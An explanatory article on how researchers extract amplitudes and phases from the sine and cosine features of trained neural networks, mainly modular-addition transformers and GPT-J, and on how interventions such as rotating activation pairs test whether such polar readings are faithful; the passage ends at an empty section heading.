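# Reading amplitude and phase from the sine and cosine features of neural networks

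## What are the amplitude and phase of a cosine and sine pair?

A neural network computes its outputs through simple arithmetic steps that use many adjustable values, called weights. Training tunes the weights until the outputs are right. For each input, the network also produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to explain what the weights and activations do. In some trained networks, researchers have found pairs of numbers that vary with the input, one as the cosine of an angle and the other as the sine of the same angle. The angle represents something such as an integer or a day of the week.

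Such a sine-cosine pair can also be described by an amplitude, which gives its size, and a phase, which gives its position in the cycle. The conversion uses a formula that Leonhard Euler published in 1748. A polar reading explains part of a network in terms of amplitudes and phases. The conversion is exact, but it works on almost any two numbers, including two that have nothing to do with a circle, so being able to compute a phase is not evidence that the network depends on it. A polar reading is faithful if tests on the network show that its later computation depends on those amplitudes and phases, and otherwise it is only a convenient way to write the numbers down.

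### A point on a circle

A point starts at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 centred where the horizontal and vertical axes cross. After the point moves counterclockwise through an angle θ around the centre, its horizontal coordinate is cos θ and its vertical coordinate is sin θ. A full turn is 360°, or 2π radians. The formulas below use radians and the worked examples use degrees.

Complex numbers pack the two coordinates into one symbol. The number x + iy, where i² = −1, stands for the point (x, y). Euler's formula is

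e^{iθ} = cos θ + i sin θ

so e^{iθ} is the point on the circle at angle θ. An exponential may look out of place here. Orloff, in *ES.1803 Topic 4 Notes*, a chapter of an MIT course, takes the formula as a definition and then checks that it obeys the usual rules of exponents. It also agrees with the infinite series for e^x: with iθ in place of x, the terms without i add up to the series for the cosine, and the terms with i to the series for the sine.

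By Pythagoras, any point (x, y) other than the centre lies at a distance r = √(x² + y²) from the centre, and this distance is the amplitude of the pair. The point's angle is θ = atan2(y, x), so x + iy = r e^{iθ}. atan2 is an arctangent that takes both coordinates instead of their ratio, because the ratio doesn't determine the angle. For example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have y/x = 1, but the first lies at 45° and the second at −135°.

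MIT OpenCourseWare's *Euler's Formula, Polar Representation* explains that adding a full turn doesn't change the angle, so 350° and −10° are the same, and that the number 0 has no angle. As a result, a little noise can change the phase to any value when a pair is very close to the centre.

Polar form is most useful for multiplication. Multiplying two points on the unit circle gives

e^{iα} · e^{iβ} = (cos α cos β − sin α sin β) + i (sin α cos β + cos α sin β) = e^{i(α + β)}

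because the two brackets are the textbook formulas for the cosine and the sine of a sum. If the points have amplitudes r₁ and r₂, the product has amplitude r₁r₂. Amplitudes multiply and angles add. In Orloff's example, the multiplier is 2i, which has amplitude 2 and angle 90°. It doubles every length and turns every point a quarter turn, so it takes 1 + i, at 45°, to −2 + 2i, at 135°. The networks in question contain only real numbers. But a network that forms the four products in the formula, and combines them with the right signs, has added two angles all the same.

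### One shifted cosine

The same arithmetic applies to a whole list of numbers. Suppose a network holds one weight for each input n from 0 to p − 1, and the weights go through k full cycles over the p inputs. Then k is the frequency, the period T = p/k is the length of one cycle, and ω = 2πk/p is the angle turned per step. On a clock face, with p = 12 and k = 1, each hour is a step of 30°. With k = 5, each hour is a step of 150°, and a cycle takes 2.4 hours.

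A list with a single frequency generally contains some cosine and some sine, c cos(ωn) + s sin(ωn). This looks like two waves but is only one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Sinusoidal Identity* (2011) proves it with Euler's formula; with the sign of the phase reversed, the proof goes as follows. Multiply the complex number c − is by e^{iωn}:

(c − is)(cos(ωn) + i sin(ωn)) = [c cos(ωn) + s sin(ωn)] + i [c sin(ωn) − s cos(ωn)]

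The first bracket, the real part of the product, is the original list. Now put c − is into polar form, as A e^{iφ}. Its vertical coordinate is −s, so its angle is atan2(−s, c). The product becomes A e^{i(ωn + φ)}, and the real part of that is A cos(ωn + φ). Hence

c cos(ωn) + s sin(ωn) = A cos(ωn + φ), with A = √(c² + s²) and φ = atan2(−s, c)

Take c = 3 and s = 4. The amplitude is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the phase is atan2(−4, 3), or about −53.1°, so

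3 cos(ωn) + 4 sin(ωn) = 5 cos(ωn − 53.1°)

Checking two angles confirms this. At ωn = 0, the left side is 3, and so is 5 cos(−53.1°). At ωn = 90°, the left side is 4, and so is 5 cos(36.9°). A negative phase makes the wave peak later than a plain cosine. Here it reaches its peak of 5 at ωn = 53.1° instead of 0.

The minus sign in atan2(−s, c) is easy to forget because the point (3, 4) itself lies at +53.1°. From here on, the phase of a weight pattern means the φ in A cos(ωn + φ). *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention, including the minus sign inside atan2. The MIT notes instead write A cos(ωt − φ), where φ is a phase lag, the angle by which the wave falls behind the cosine, so the example has a phase of +53.1°. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja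 and colleagues, 2025) writes cos(2πf(i − s)/n), where n is the size of the clock, i is the input, f is the frequency and s is a shift measured in input steps. Multiplying this shift by −2πf/n gives the phase φ used here.

A single paper can even mix conventions. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the phase in one derivation and adds it in the integral that follows, and the k inside its cosines already includes the factor 2π/p. These choices don't affect the results, but they matter when comparing phases across papers. For example, a statement that one phase is twice another remains true after a change of sign only if both phases change sign.

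### Modular addition and the parts of a network

Much of the evidence on sine-cosine pairs comes from one small problem, modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. On a clock face, where p is 12, nine plus five is two. A circle suits this task because ω = 2πk/p, so moving p steps makes exactly k full turns and ends at the starting point. The sum a + b and its remainder are therefore at the same point, and taking the remainder requires no separate step.

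Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network on this task with p = 113. The network saw 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions in training and learned to answer the rest. They found that it maps its inputs to sines and cosines at a few frequencies. One of these is k = 14, which gives a step of about 44.6° and a period of about 8.07, so two inputs eight apart are close together on the circle. Yip and colleagues studied p = 59, and He and colleagues studied p = 23.

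The network of Nanda and colleagues is a transformer, the design behind most large language models, but with only one layer. Its input is a sequence of three tokens: the number a, the number b and an equals sign. In a language model, tokens are pieces of text. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on interpretability for non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

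Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at that number's position. The **embedding** is the matrix that turns this list into a vector of working values, 128 in the network of Nanda and colleagues. Because only one entry is nonzero, the embedding is in effect a look-up table with one vector for each input. Each working value therefore has a list of p weights, one for each input, which can follow a cosine.

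The **residual stream** is the working vector at each token position. Every later component reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. Large models differ from small ones mainly in scale. The 32-layer model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

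Two kinds of component come in between. **Attention** copies information from one position to another, which brings a and b together at the equals sign. In the networks of Yip and colleagues, the attention is constant and gives each number a weight of one half. The **MLP layer** (multilayer perceptron) then works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons, 512 in the network of Nanda and colleagues. A **neuron** multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products to get its **preactivation**. It then applies a nonlinear function to this sum, usually the **ReLU** in these networks, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

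At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into **logits**, one score for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the largest logit. In the networks of Yip and colleagues, nearly all of each logit comes from the MLP layer. To a good approximation, the logit for an answer c is the sum, over all neurons, of the neuron's ReLU output times a weight that depends on c. Every neuron therefore has two lists of p weights, an input weight for each possible input and an output weight for each possible answer. In the notation of He and colleagues, the input weights are α cos(ωj + φ) and the output weights are β cos(ωj + ψ), where j runs over the p values. The offsets φ and ψ are the neuron's input phase and output phase.

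### Two quantities that share the name "phase"

The input phase φ describes a neuron's weight pattern. The neuron's weights for all p inputs together determine φ, which is fixed once training ends. Researchers also use "phase" for a pair of activations, meaning the angle θ = atan2(y, x) of two numbers x and y that the network computes for one input. This angle changes with the input.

A neuron's preactivation combines the activation pair with the neuron's pair of weights. Suppose a network represents the hour n on a clock face by the activation pair (cos θ, sin θ), with θ = 30° × n, and a neuron applies weights 3 and 4 to this pair. Its preactivation is 3 cos θ + 4 sin θ, which equals 5 cos(θ − 53.1°) by the conversion above. The activation pair's phase changes with the hour, but the neuron's phase is always −53.1°.

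| Hour n | Angle θ of the activation pair | Preactivation | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60° | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| 4 | 120° | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 240° | −4.96 | 0 |
| 11 | 330° | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In general, if a neuron's weights have amplitude A and phase φ, and the activation pair it reads has amplitude r (its distance from the centre) and angle θ, the preactivation is A r cos(θ + φ). The preactivation is largest when θ = −φ, which in this example is 53.1°, a little before two o'clock. Doubling either amplitude doubles the preactivation without moving the peak.

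### Observing and intervening

The clock example starts from a known pair, but in a trained network the researcher first has to find the pair among hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers often use four techniques to do this.

The **discrete Fourier transform** rewrites a list of p values as a sum of cosines and sines of different frequencies. For an odd p, He and colleagues use one constant, (p − 1)/2 cosines and (p − 1)/2 sines. This gives p coefficients for p values, so no information is lost. With p = 23 there are 11 frequencies, and the two coefficients at each one correspond to c and s above, up to a scale factor. A frequency with much more power (squared amplitude) than its neighbours is a Fourier peak. The transform returns amplitudes and phases for any list, including a list of random numbers.

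**Principal component analysis** treats the activations for many inputs as points in a high-dimensional space and finds the directions in which they vary most. Researchers often plot the activations along the first two directions, and sometimes the inputs lie in order around a circle. A **linear probe** is a weighted sum of activations, with weights that the researcher fits to predict a quantity chosen in advance. Two probes, one for the cosine of an angle and one for its sine, together give an estimate of the angle.

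All three techniques leave the network unchanged. *PatchLens* calls such methods observational, since they show what a model represents, and distinguishes them from interventional methods, which show what it uses. The main interventional method is **activation patching**, in which the researcher replaces an activation while the network is running, often with its value on a different input, and measures how the output changes. If a network stores the hour in the angle of a pair, and its later steps depend on that angle, then replacing the pair for three o'clock with the pair for five should change the answer for, say, "four hours from now" from seven to nine.

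## How are amplitude and phase extracted from a trained network?

Researchers have to find the sine and cosine pair and measure its angle before they can replace the pair for three o'clock with the pair for five. The measurement takes a few lines of code. Most mistakes happen when its assumptions fail, because the formulas still return an amplitude and a phase when the two numbers trace an ellipse, are mostly noise, or do not represent a continuous angle.

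### The steps

Suppose the network represents a quantity n that takes the values 0 to p − 1.

1. Run the network on every value of n and record the activations, or read off the weights for every value. The result is a table with one row for each value and one column for each neuron or other direction.
2. Subtract each column's mean from that column.
3. Apply the discrete Fourier transform down each column.
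4. Add up the power at each frequency over all columns, and keep the frequencies with the most.
5. For each of these frequencies, find the plane that contains the circle. If h_n is row n of the table, two vectors span this plane: u = (2/p) Σ h_n cos(ωn) and v = (2/p) Σ h_n sin(ωn).
6. Project the rows onto two perpendicular directions in the plane, which gives coordinates x and y for each n. Check that x and y are waves of equal size, a quarter of a cycle apart. This is the case exactly when u and v are perpendicular and equally long.
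7. Convert each (x, y) into an amplitude √(x² + y²) and an angle atan2(y, x).
8. Report how much of the variance each frequency explains.

A neuron's input weights form a single column, so there is no plane to find and steps 5 and 6 are unnecessary. Step 7 gives one amplitude and one phase for the whole column.

Step 2 is easy to skip, but skipping it can make the angles wrong. For example, if a point moves around a circle of radius 1 centred at (2, 0), its angle measured from (0, 0) always stays between −30° and 30°, even over many full turns.

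### Formulas for a list of weights

He and colleagues first compare the weights w_j with a cosine and a sine of the same frequency:

g_c = √(2/p) Σ w_j cos(ωj) and g_s = √(2/p) Σ w_j sin(ωj)

They then convert the two results into an amplitude and a phase:

α = √(2/p) · √(g_c² + g_s²) and φ = atan2(−g_s, g_c)

The first √(2/p) scales the cosine and sine lists to length 1, and the second restores the scale of the weights. For the earlier example, 3 cos(ωj) + 4 sin(ωj), with p = 23, the two sums are 34.5 and 46, so g_c is about 10.17 and g_s about 13.56. The amplitude is again 5 and the phase −53.1°.

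Fourier transform software usually returns one complex number per frequency, X = Σ w_j e^{−iωj}. The amplitude is 2|X|/p, and the phase is the angle of X, with no sign change. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also defines the phase as the angle of a complex coefficient, but only when the coefficient is nonzero.

Even a list of random numbers has a strongest frequency, so step 4 needs a threshold. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, divides the magnitude of the largest Fourier coefficient by the average magnitude of all coefficients except the constant. The networks in that paper have 256 neurons and add modulo 97. A pure cosine would score 48, and random numbers score 2 to 3. Most neurons scored above 7.5 and the rest below 5. Silencing the low-scoring neurons changed the accuracy by only 0.04 percentage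 points on average.

### How much the wave explains

A cosine of amplitude α has variance α²/2. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full set of p inputs, so their variances add. The share of the variance that one wave explains is therefore α²/2 divided by the total variance. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, the strongest frequency explains more than 96% of the variance of the preactivation for most neurons, and more than 98% for the output weights.

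A fitted cosine can have the right phase even when it explains a lower share of the variance. Swaroop found that the input weights of ReLU neurons were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. The best cosine fit to a perfect square wave has the right frequency and phase but explains only about 81% of the variance. The rest lies at odd multiples of the frequency k, such as 3k and 5k.

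Swaroop also rebuilt networks from the extracted frequencies and phases, using ideal square waves for the input weights and ideal cosines for the output weights, with every amplitude set to 1. The rebuilt networks answered 99.9% of the test questions correctly, about as many as the originals. Networks rebuilt the same way from random weights answered roughly 1 in 97 correctly, which is chance. This shows that the phases contain enough information to do the task, but not that the original network uses them. When Swaroop trained networks on data with 30% wrong labels, the trained networks scored 0.40% and the rebuilt versions 95.8%.

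### Activations that depend on two inputs

Once attention has brought a and b together, an activation depends on both numbers. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, handle this case for p = 113 by recording each activation for all 12,769 input pairs and applying the transform in both directions:

f(a, b) = Σ F(k, l) e^{2πi(ka + lb)/113}, with k and l running from −56 to 56

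Each coefficient F(k, l) is a complex number with a size r and an angle. Because the activation is real, the coefficient at (−k, −l) has the same size and the opposite angle. The two terms therefore add up to one real wave:

2r cos(2π(ka + lb + s)/113)

The amplitude is 2r. The phase s counts 113ths of a full turn, so multiplying it by 2π/113 gives radians.

Bushnaq and colleagues label each activation with its main waves and their shares of the variance, for example 70% for cos(7a + 7b) and 30% for cos(31a + 31b), with the factor 2π/113 left out. Their labels omit the phase, so the cosine and the sine of the same angle get the same label. The product cos(ka) cos(kb) equals half of cos(k(a + b)) plus half of cos(k(a − b)), so it appears as two waves with 50% each. Bushnaq and colleagues write it as a product when that makes the label shorter.

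For modular addition, a useful summary is the fraction of activation variance that depends only on the sum, which *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) calls the Fourier fraction. To compute it, one averages each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum, subtracts the overall mean, and divides the variance that remains by the total variance. The product above has a Fourier fraction of one half because the wave in a − b averages to zero. The measure combines all neurons and gives large activations more weight, so it can change when some neurons' activations grow, even if a later layer could still form the same set of signals from them.

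### Finding the plane

Some researchers find the strongest directions first, then check which frequencies they contain. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) studied a network that reads its inputs a and b one after another and adds them modulo 113. Rangamani applied singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how strongly a matrix acts along them, to the unembedding and found 12 important directions, forming six pairs with one dominant frequency each. Rangamani then projected the network's last internal state onto these directions and fitted a cosine and a sine of ω(a + b), with relative errors between 0.3% and 1.7%.

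In the embedding of the same network, however, the strongest direction mixed frequency 47 with frequency 29. A phase computed from such a direction is not the phase of either frequency. Using the vectors u and v from step 5 avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the frequency before looking for the plane.

Principal component analysis has a different weakness. It ranks directions by variance, regardless of whether they affect later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with their own method, which also accounts for how each direction affects the next layer. They inspected the first 25 directions between the attention and the MLP layer in each of five networks. Fourteen of the principal components appeared to have no effect later in the network, compared with three of the directions from their method.

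Researchers studying a large language model have no modulus from which to predict the periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on 360 consecutive whole numbers. They centred the residual stream after the first layer, applied the Fourier transform over the numbers and averaged the spectra over all dimensions. The averaged spectrum peaked at periods 2, 5 and 10. They added period 100, partly because its component was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

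They then restricted the analysis to the numbers 0 to 99, because the first principal component jumps at 100. They used principal component analysis to reduce the residual stream to 100 dimensions, then used linear regression to express these dimensions as a combination of the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods. The fitted vectors for each period serve as u and v. As a check, they fitted the circle of period 100 without the numbers that end in 3, then projected those numbers onto it. Each fell close to its expected position, with 93 between 89 and 95.

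The result still depends on choices in the set-up, such as how many numbers are used. The peak at period 2 disappeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark used 361 numbers instead of 360. A wave with period 2 completes 180 cycles over 360 numbers but 180.5 over 361, so its power spreads over several frequencies and the peak becomes lower. This doesn't happen in modular addition, because every wave completes a whole number of cycles over the p inputs.

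Slow waves are also hard to separate from a straight line. Over the numbers 0 to 99, the sine of period 100 has a correlation of about −0.78 with the number itself. The amplitude and phase at period 100 can therefore depend on whether the regression includes a linear term. In GPT-J, the fitted vectors for this sine and the linear term overlapped, while the others were mostly perpendicular.

### When the circle is an ellipse

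If the two numbers of a pair differ in size, the conversion distorts both the angle and the amplitude. Suppose x = 2 cos θ and y = sin θ:

| True angle θ | Computed angle | Computed amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 2.00 |
| 30° | 16.1° | 1.80 |
| 45° | 26.6° | 1.58 |
| 60° | 40.9° | 1.32 |
| 90° | 90° | 1.00 |

The computed amplitude varies between 1 and 2 although only the angle changed. A researcher could easily take this variation for a second quantity that the network stores, such as confidence. Euler's formula shows where the error comes from:

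2 cos θ + i sin θ = 1.5 e^{iθ} + 0.5 e^{−iθ}

The ellipse is the sum of motion around a large circle and motion around a small circle in the opposite direction. The angle error therefore goes through two cycles per turn, and its maximum here is 19.5°.

The same error occurs in optics, where engineers measure surfaces from the phase of interference patterns. In *Fourier spectra for nonuniform phase-shifting algorithms based on principal component analysis*, Servin, Padilla and colleagues (2019) showed that principal component analysis gives an ellipse whose axes line up with x and y, so rescaling one coordinate is enough to turn it into a circle. They multiply x by the ratio of the sum of |y| to the sum of |x|, both taken over all data points. In the example above the ratio is 0.5, so x becomes cos θ and every computed angle is correct.

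In an example with three images, where the ratio was 0.432, Servin and colleagues found that the correction lowered the gain in signal-to-noise ratio from 1.96 to 1.2. They still preferred it because the uncorrected phase error was too large to accept. Using the ratio also requires data that cover the circle fairly evenly. If most inputs lie near θ = 0, |x| is large for that reason alone.

Researchers usually know n, and therefore θ = ωn, for each input, so they can use a better method. They can fit x and y as combinations of cos θ and sin θ and then invert the fit. This also corrects the tilted ellipse that arises when the two waves are not a quarter of a cycle apart.

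Either correction changes the description but not the network. A neuron with weights 1 and 2 on the pair (2 cos θ, sin θ) has the preactivation 2 cos θ + 2 sin θ. A neuron with both weights equal to 2 on the circular pair (cos θ, sin θ) has the same preactivation. Whether the ellipse affects the computation therefore depends on the weights applied to the two features.

### Noise and very small amplitudes

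Suppose each number in a pair contains a random error with standard deviation σ. If the amplitude A is much larger than σ, the typical phase error is about σ/A radians. For A = 10σ this is 0.1 radians, or 5.7°.

The estimated amplitude is too high on average because errors in x and y increase the average squared distance from the centre. x² + y² averages A² + 2σ², and for large A the estimated amplitude is too high by about σ²/(2A) on average. At A = 0 the phase is undefined, but the code still returns a random angle and an amplitude that averages 1.25σ. If σ is known, subtracting 2σ² from x² + y² removes the bias from the squared amplitude.

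A weight pattern gives a more precise phase than a single activation pair because the transform averages over p inputs. If each weight has an independent error σ, the pattern's cosine and sine coefficients, c and s, each have an error of σ√(2/p), which is about 0.13σ for p = 113.

Near-zero neurons can still distort a result. Swaroop trained some networks with a squaring function instead of the ReLU, and about 47% of their neurons had input weights within 0.0001 of zero. Swaroop tested whether a neuron's output phase matches the sum of its two input phases. The correlation was 0.940 with the near-zero neurons included and above 0.999 without them. The score used to pick out periodic neurons does not filter them out, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves it unchanged, so a minimum amplitude is also needed.

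### Averages of angles

Phases wrap around, so ordinary statistics can fail badly. The ordinary average of 350° and 10° is 180°, although both angles are close to 0°. The circular mean avoids this by turning each angle φ into the point e^{iφ}, averaging the points and taking the angle of the result. The average point's distance R from the origin measures how closely the angles agree. R is 1 if the angles are all equal and 0 if the points cancel out, leaving no mean angle. For 350° and 10°, R is about 0.98.

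Phase differences also wrap around at 360°. The difference between 350° and 10° is 20°, not 340°, so code should bring every difference into the range from −180° to 180° before measuring errors. Swaroop measures the relation between two sets of phases with a circular correlation, which treats 359° and 1° as close together.

### Where zero is and which way is forward

A phase depends on which input the researcher calls zero. If the labels all go up by one, the phase of every weight pattern falls by ω, which is 44.6° for k = 14 and p = 113. The cosine lists of He and colleagues run from j = 1 to p, while arrays in many programming languages begin at 0, so lining up the two without adjusting the index shifts every phase by ω. The size of the shift depends on the frequency. Weight patterns over the same inputs that share a frequency shift by the same amount, so the differences between their phases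 don't change.

For a perfect circle, principal component analysis fixes the plane but not the directions of the two axes within it, because every direction in the plane has equal variance. It also doesn't fix the sign of each axis, and flipping one axis reverses the direction in which the angle increases. Two runs of the same network can therefore give different angles for the same input. A researcher can remove this ambiguity by placing input 0 at 0° and requiring input 1 to lie at +ω. The regression on cosines and sines does this automatically.

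Direction also affects the frequency label. For whole numbers n,

cos(2π(p − k)n/p + φ) = cos(2πkn/p − φ)

because the two angles inside the cosines differ only in sign and by n full turns. Frequencies k and p − k therefore describe the same waves, with the sign of the phase reversed. This is why Rangamani lists only the frequencies 1 to 56 for p = 113.

The folding can hide a simple pattern. In the networks of Yip and colleagues, where p = 59, a neuron's second-strongest frequency is almost always twice its strongest. Neurons whose strongest frequency is 12 have 24 as their second, but for neurons at 22 the second appears as 15, because twice 22 is 44 and 59 − 44 = 15. Comparing the phases at 22 and 15 also requires reversing the sign of the phase at 15.

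### Period 2

A wave of period 2 turns by 180° per step, so at whole numbers its cosine alternates between 1 and −1 and its sine is always 0. Plotted as (cosine, sine) pairs, these values all lie on the horizontal axis and do not trace a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the sine component at period 2 was negligible in GPT-J, which follows from the arithmetic and would be true of any model.

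A list of weights with this period can't determine an amplitude and a phase separately, because

A cos(πn + φ) = A cos φ · (−1)^n

At period 2, an amplitude of 2 with a phase of 60° gives the same weights as an amplitude of 1 with a phase of 0°, so only one signed number can be measured. Code should handle this frequency separately, using X/p instead of 2|X|/p, where p is the number of inputs. The problem arises only when p is even, so it doesn't affect modular addition with p = 59 or p = 113. In a language model, a period-2 component can distinguish even numbers from odd ones, but a researcher can't rotate it to an angle between the two.

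## What would make a polar reading faithful rather than merely convenient?

The best argument that polar readings are merely convenient is that converting to polar coordinates neither adds nor loses information. Wherever the amplitude is above zero, a pair (x, y) determines an amplitude r and an angle θ, and these determine the pair again through x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. Any statement about r and θ can therefore be translated into one about x and y, just as a temperature in Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit. On this argument, we can judge a change of coordinates only by how convenient it is, not by whether it is true.

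A network also never has to compute an angle. Suppose the angle of an activation pair represents the sum a + b, so that θ = ω(a + b), and the logit for each answer c is r cos(θ − ωc). This logit is largest at c = a + b. The formula looks like a comparison of two angles, but

r cos(θ − ωc) = x cos(ωc) + y sin(ωc)

and for any given c, cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) are constants that the unembedding can store as weights. On a clock face, the logit for one o'clock is 0.87x + 0.5y, and the logit for three o'clock is simply y. The network multiplies two numbers by two constants and adds the results, without an arctangent or a square root.

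Both points are correct, but a polar reading could still be faithful. In this example, the winning answer depends on θ and not on r, which is a fact about the network that could have been otherwise.

### What faithfulness means

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful interpretation as one that reflects the model's true reasoning process. They add that the field has no standard definition, so researchers devise their own tests. They also argue that an interpretation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. By this standard, the networks that Swaroop rebuilt from ones trained on wrong labels do not describe how the originals behaved, because the rebuilt networks succeeded where the originals failed.

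A polar reading that matches a network's decisions may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that some tests assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Modular addition is a counterexample, because some networks multiply two points on a circle, others average them, and both methods give the right answers. An explanation, such as a neat plot of a circle, can also convince readers and still miss the computation, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility.

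*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a more exact definition with two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means the explanation predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance. Validity means training has prepared the model for the altered states those interventions create. The definition concerns scores for how much each part of an input matters, but it carries over well to polar readings. Agreement is testable, but validity is harder to meet because developers don't normally train networks on rotated activations. The practical substitute is to keep altered activations close to those that real inputs produce.

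Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on philosophical work holding that an internal feature represents something only if the model uses the feature in a way that explains its success at the task. An intervention that merely disturbs the output doesn't show that the model uses the feature in this way.

### Rotating the pair

The most specific prediction of a polar reading is that turning the pair through a known angle moves the answer by a known number of steps. To test it, let h be the activation, a vector of d numbers, and let μ be its mean over all inputs. Let U be a matrix with d rows and two columns, where the columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the plane of the circle. Then Uᵀ(h − μ) is the pair (x, y), measured from the centre. Let I be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves a pair unchanged, and let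 R_δ be the matrix that turns a pair by the angle δ, taking (x, y) to (x cos δ − y sin δ, x sin δ + y cos δ). The intervention replaces h with

h' = h + U(R_δ − I)Uᵀ(h − μ)

Since the columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, UᵀU = I, and the new pair is

Uᵀ(h' − μ) = Uᵀ(h − μ) + (R_δ − I)Uᵀ(h − μ) = R_δ Uᵀ(h − μ)

The amplitude is still r and the angle is now θ + δ. The part of h outside the plane stays the same. With θ = ω(a + b), the logit for c becomes

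r cos(θ + δ − ωc) = r cos(ω(a + b + δ/ω − c))

which is largest at c = a + b + δ/ω. The answer should therefore shift by δ/ω steps. On the clock face, a rotation of 60° should make it two hours later.

This form of the prediction requires δ to be a whole number of steps. With k = 14 and p = 113, the nearest points on the circle are only 3.2° apart and belong to numbers that differ by eight. A rotation of 3.2° therefore moves the answer down by eight, rather than up by a fourteenth of a step. If a network uses several frequencies, moving the answer by m steps requires rotating every plane at once, each by its own angle ωm, because any frequency left unrotated still favours the old answer.

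The researcher should choose the rotation angle δ before looking at the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) rotated pairs of features in a network that predicts fluid flow past a cylinder, to shift its predictions by eight frames. The best version reduced the error by 26.1%, while scaling single features or holding them constant increased it. This shows that rotation is a useful way to control the network, but it is weaker evidence for a polar reading because an optimiser chose the angles to fit the target. Eight frames were about a third of a cycle, so a polar reading would have predicted in advance a rotation of roughly 120° for pairs at the main frequency.

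A good control changes only the predicted shift. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026), which transplants activations between tasks with a cyclic structure, uses donors with the wrong shift and keeps the rest of the procedure fixed. A rotation can be tested similarly by using several values of δ and checking that each produces the shift predicted for it. Rotating a random plane by the same angle shows how much the output changes under a rotation that has nothing to do with the proposed phase.

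### Changing the amplitude

The matching intervention on the amplitude is

h' = h + (s − 1)UUᵀ(h − μ)

where s is zero or a positive number. It multiplies the pair by s and leaves the angle alone. In the example with one frequency, every logit is multiplied by s, so the answer stays the same and its lead over the others grows or shrinks. With several frequencies, the amplitude sets how much each one counts, and scaling one of them can change the answer.

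Amplitude and phase may not always have separate effects. For example, a neuron that responds only when its input passes a threshold may switch on because the amplitude rose or because the angle changed. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) varied both in a language model, setting a pair of weekday features to 100 angles and to amplitudes from 0 to 2, and found that the model's answer followed the angle.

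Another test combines the amplitude from one input with the phase from another. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) applies this to four image classifiers, using feature magnitudes from one image and phases or signs from another. By the last block, 75% to 91% of predictions followed the image that supplied the phases or signs. In the smaller models, replacing each image's magnitudes with an average left accuracy near its normal 78%, while randomising the phases cut it to about 2%. Yıldırım also checked that magnitudes still differed between images, because swapping equal magnitudes would not show whether they matter. On a perfect circle, all inputs have equal amplitudes, so only scaling can test the amplitude.

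As Yıldırım points out, the analyst, not the model, performed the Fourier transform that produced some of these phases. The predictions still followed them, so an output can depend on a phase that the network never computes.

The length of a whole activation is a different quantity from the amplitude of one pair. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found that altering only the direction of the last token's activation in the later layers of three language models changed their answers, while altering only its length had almost no effect. They suggest that length mainly affects how sharp the final probabilities are. Their result doesn't show what distance from the centre of a particular circle does.

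### Angles between the observed values, and fewer numbers

A network with p inputs may produce only p points on a circle, and a table of those points would describe them as well as a polar reading does. The polar reading is more informative if it also predicts what happens between the points. On the clock face, rotating an hour's point by 15°, halfway to the next hour, should leave the two hours tied. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a broader test, which moves activations along a fitted curve and checks whether the outputs follow a matching path. When the logits are a weighted sum of x and y, as above, they change smoothly between the points whatever the network normally does. The test therefore provides stronger evidence when several nonlinear layers separate the activations from the outputs.

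Needing fewer numbers can also justify a polar reading. With p = 113, a neuron has 113 input weights and 113 output weights. If each list is a pure wave, one frequency, two amplitudes and two phases can replace all 226 weights. Cosine and sine coefficients would compress the lists equally well, but a simple relation between the phases would favour the polar form. For example, if the output phase is always twice the input phase, the polar form needs one number fewer, and the same relation is much clumsier to write with cosine and sine coefficients.

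Yip and colleagues test an explanation by asking how much computation it takes to prove a bound on the network's behaviour from it. Running the network on every input also proves the bound but explains nothing, so a proof that uses the explanation has to take less computation. A short description is still limited evidence of faithfulness, because it may cover most of the weights but miss a small part that changes some answers.

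### Substitution, ablation and controls

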